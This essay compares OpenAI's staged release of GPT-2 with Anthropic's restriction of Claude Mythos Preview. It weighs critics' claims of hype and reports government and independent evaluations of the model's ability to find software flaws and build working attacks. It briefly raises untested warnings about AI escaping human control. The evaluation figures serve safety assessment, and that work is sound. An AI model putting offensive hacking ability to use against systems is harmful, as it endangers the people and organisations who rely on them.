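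Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy work at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, came to a similar view. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing such forecasts to bets on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but badly wrong about when. Clark also thought it was dangerous to use imagined future risks to justify policy now, because governments rarely give back the powers they acquire.

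The delay did little to stop determined people from getting GPT-2, but it gave the Cornell and Middlebury researchers time to report before OpenAI made an irreversible decision. They could have done most of the same work after a full release, but too late to affect the release. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's results or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might still change its plans. Being able to change them was useful only until someone else published an equivalent model. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a full staged release, so the last few months served more as practice than as protection.

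The engineer Chip Huyen said in 2019 that releasing GPT-2 in stages had not helped much, because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that some experts still recommended staged release, and that it was hard to carry out. Stability AI, for example, offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the parameters, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

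The best defence of OpenAI is that a temporary measure with few drawbacks can be right even if the feared harm never occurs. In February 2019 the company did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems. It could release the model later, but it could not recall the model once released. Researchers had smaller versions to work with, so a false alarm, in Kaivanto's sense, would have done only modest harm. This defence is strong for February, weaker for August, when OpenAI knew about the replications, and hardly applies to November.

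### Whether people stopped believing

The defence would also fail if the false alarm made people ignore a later, accurate warning, because withholding GPT-2 would then have been harmful. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI companies no longer deserve to be believed. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he points out that Clark and Dario and Daniela Amodei worked on GPT-2 before they founded Anthropic, and accuses them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

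Marcus's argument is about how companies behave, and it does not measure what listeners believe. A survey that followed trust in developers' warnings from before 2019 could test the claim, as could an experiment that told only some participants about GPT-2 before showing everyone the same new warning, but Marcus cites neither.

In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport complains that newspapers and officials panicked when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that many people took the company at its word. If GPT-2 had badly damaged the credibility of such warnings, these audiences should have been harder to alarm. Researchers may have become more sceptical than journalists, but they also had a simpler reason for doubt, since a company gains from describing its product as powerful. Newport would discount almost everything AI companies claim until outsiders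 have verified it, which is sensible advice whether or not GPT-2 was a false alarm.

One uneventful outcome should do little damage to a developer's reputation if the developer warned of a small risk. Suppose a listener thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or to be exaggerating. An honest developer warns when it sees a 10% chance of serious harm, and an exaggerator's warnings never come true. After one warning and no harm, the listener should lower the probability that the developer is honest from 50% to 47%. Seven such warnings would lower it to 32%. But if honest developers warned only when harm was 90% likely, a single uneventful outcome would lower it to 9%. The listener therefore needs to know how likely the developer thought the harm was, and OpenAI's announcement gave no figure.

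### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview resembled the GPT-2 decision, but outsiders could check much more of Anthropic's case. Anthropic limited the model to defensive security work by 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and by more than 40 other organisations. It claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and could often write working attacks on them. In one test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts.

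Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result showed that the model could attack small, weakly protected systems, not that it could attack well-defended ones. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of the model finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts in May.

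The programmer Simon Willison had said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, though he expected the caution to be justified this time. After AISI published its analysis, Willison wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) that it backed up Anthropic's claims.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) confirmed only part of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. It combined about 15 sets of tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, mostly in building attacks on known flaws, while its advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also jumped. The security company AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.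 In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

Marcus treats Anthropic's release of a public version in June as proof that the danger was never real. But that version, Fable 5, had filters, and defenders had been repairing flaws since April. The absence of a disaster is as weak a test of the danger here as it was with GPT-2.

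### What makes a warning checkable

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed ability | Writing text that people believe | Finding software flaws and building attacks |
| Measure | A credibility score devised for the study | Exercises that AISI had also given to earlier models |
| Other evidence open to outsiders | Samples and smaller versions | Repaired flaws, some with public catalogue numbers |
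| Gap between the test and real harm | Whether anyone would run a campaign | Whether attacks would work against active defenders |
| Stated condition for wider release | No fixed level of credibility or misuse | Safeguards that Anthropic would first try on a less dangerous model |

The largest difference is that AISI had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so readers could see how far Mythos Preview stood above its predecessors. They could not judge GPT-2's credibility score of 6.91 in the same way, because nobody had established what score would make a model dangerous. AISI does expect exercises without defenders to become too easy to tell the strongest models apart, though, and is building harder ones.

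Testers also need to be free to publish results the developer dislikes. OpenAI chose its partners and negotiated an agreement with each. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. Outsiders can also check some claims about software flaws without access to the model, as the curl maintainers could by judging Anthropic's claim against their own code. The evidence for a flaw has to stay secret until the flaw is fixed, but it can be published afterward.

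A developer can make its decisions easier to check by saying in advance which result would decide them. In February 2019, OpenAI could have promised to publish the full model if readers found its text no more credible than text from the next-largest version. Cornell's credibility scores would then have settled whether to publish. Instead, OpenAI cited the scores as a reason after seeing them.

Warnings that humans could lose control of AI are much harder to check, because nobody has a test for an AI's ability to escape human control. In a discussion of his retrospective, *GPT2, Five Years On*, Clark argued that more people, including some with links to governments, should track particular AI abilities as they develop. He thought a sensible debate was hardly possible without good facts, though they would not guarantee one.
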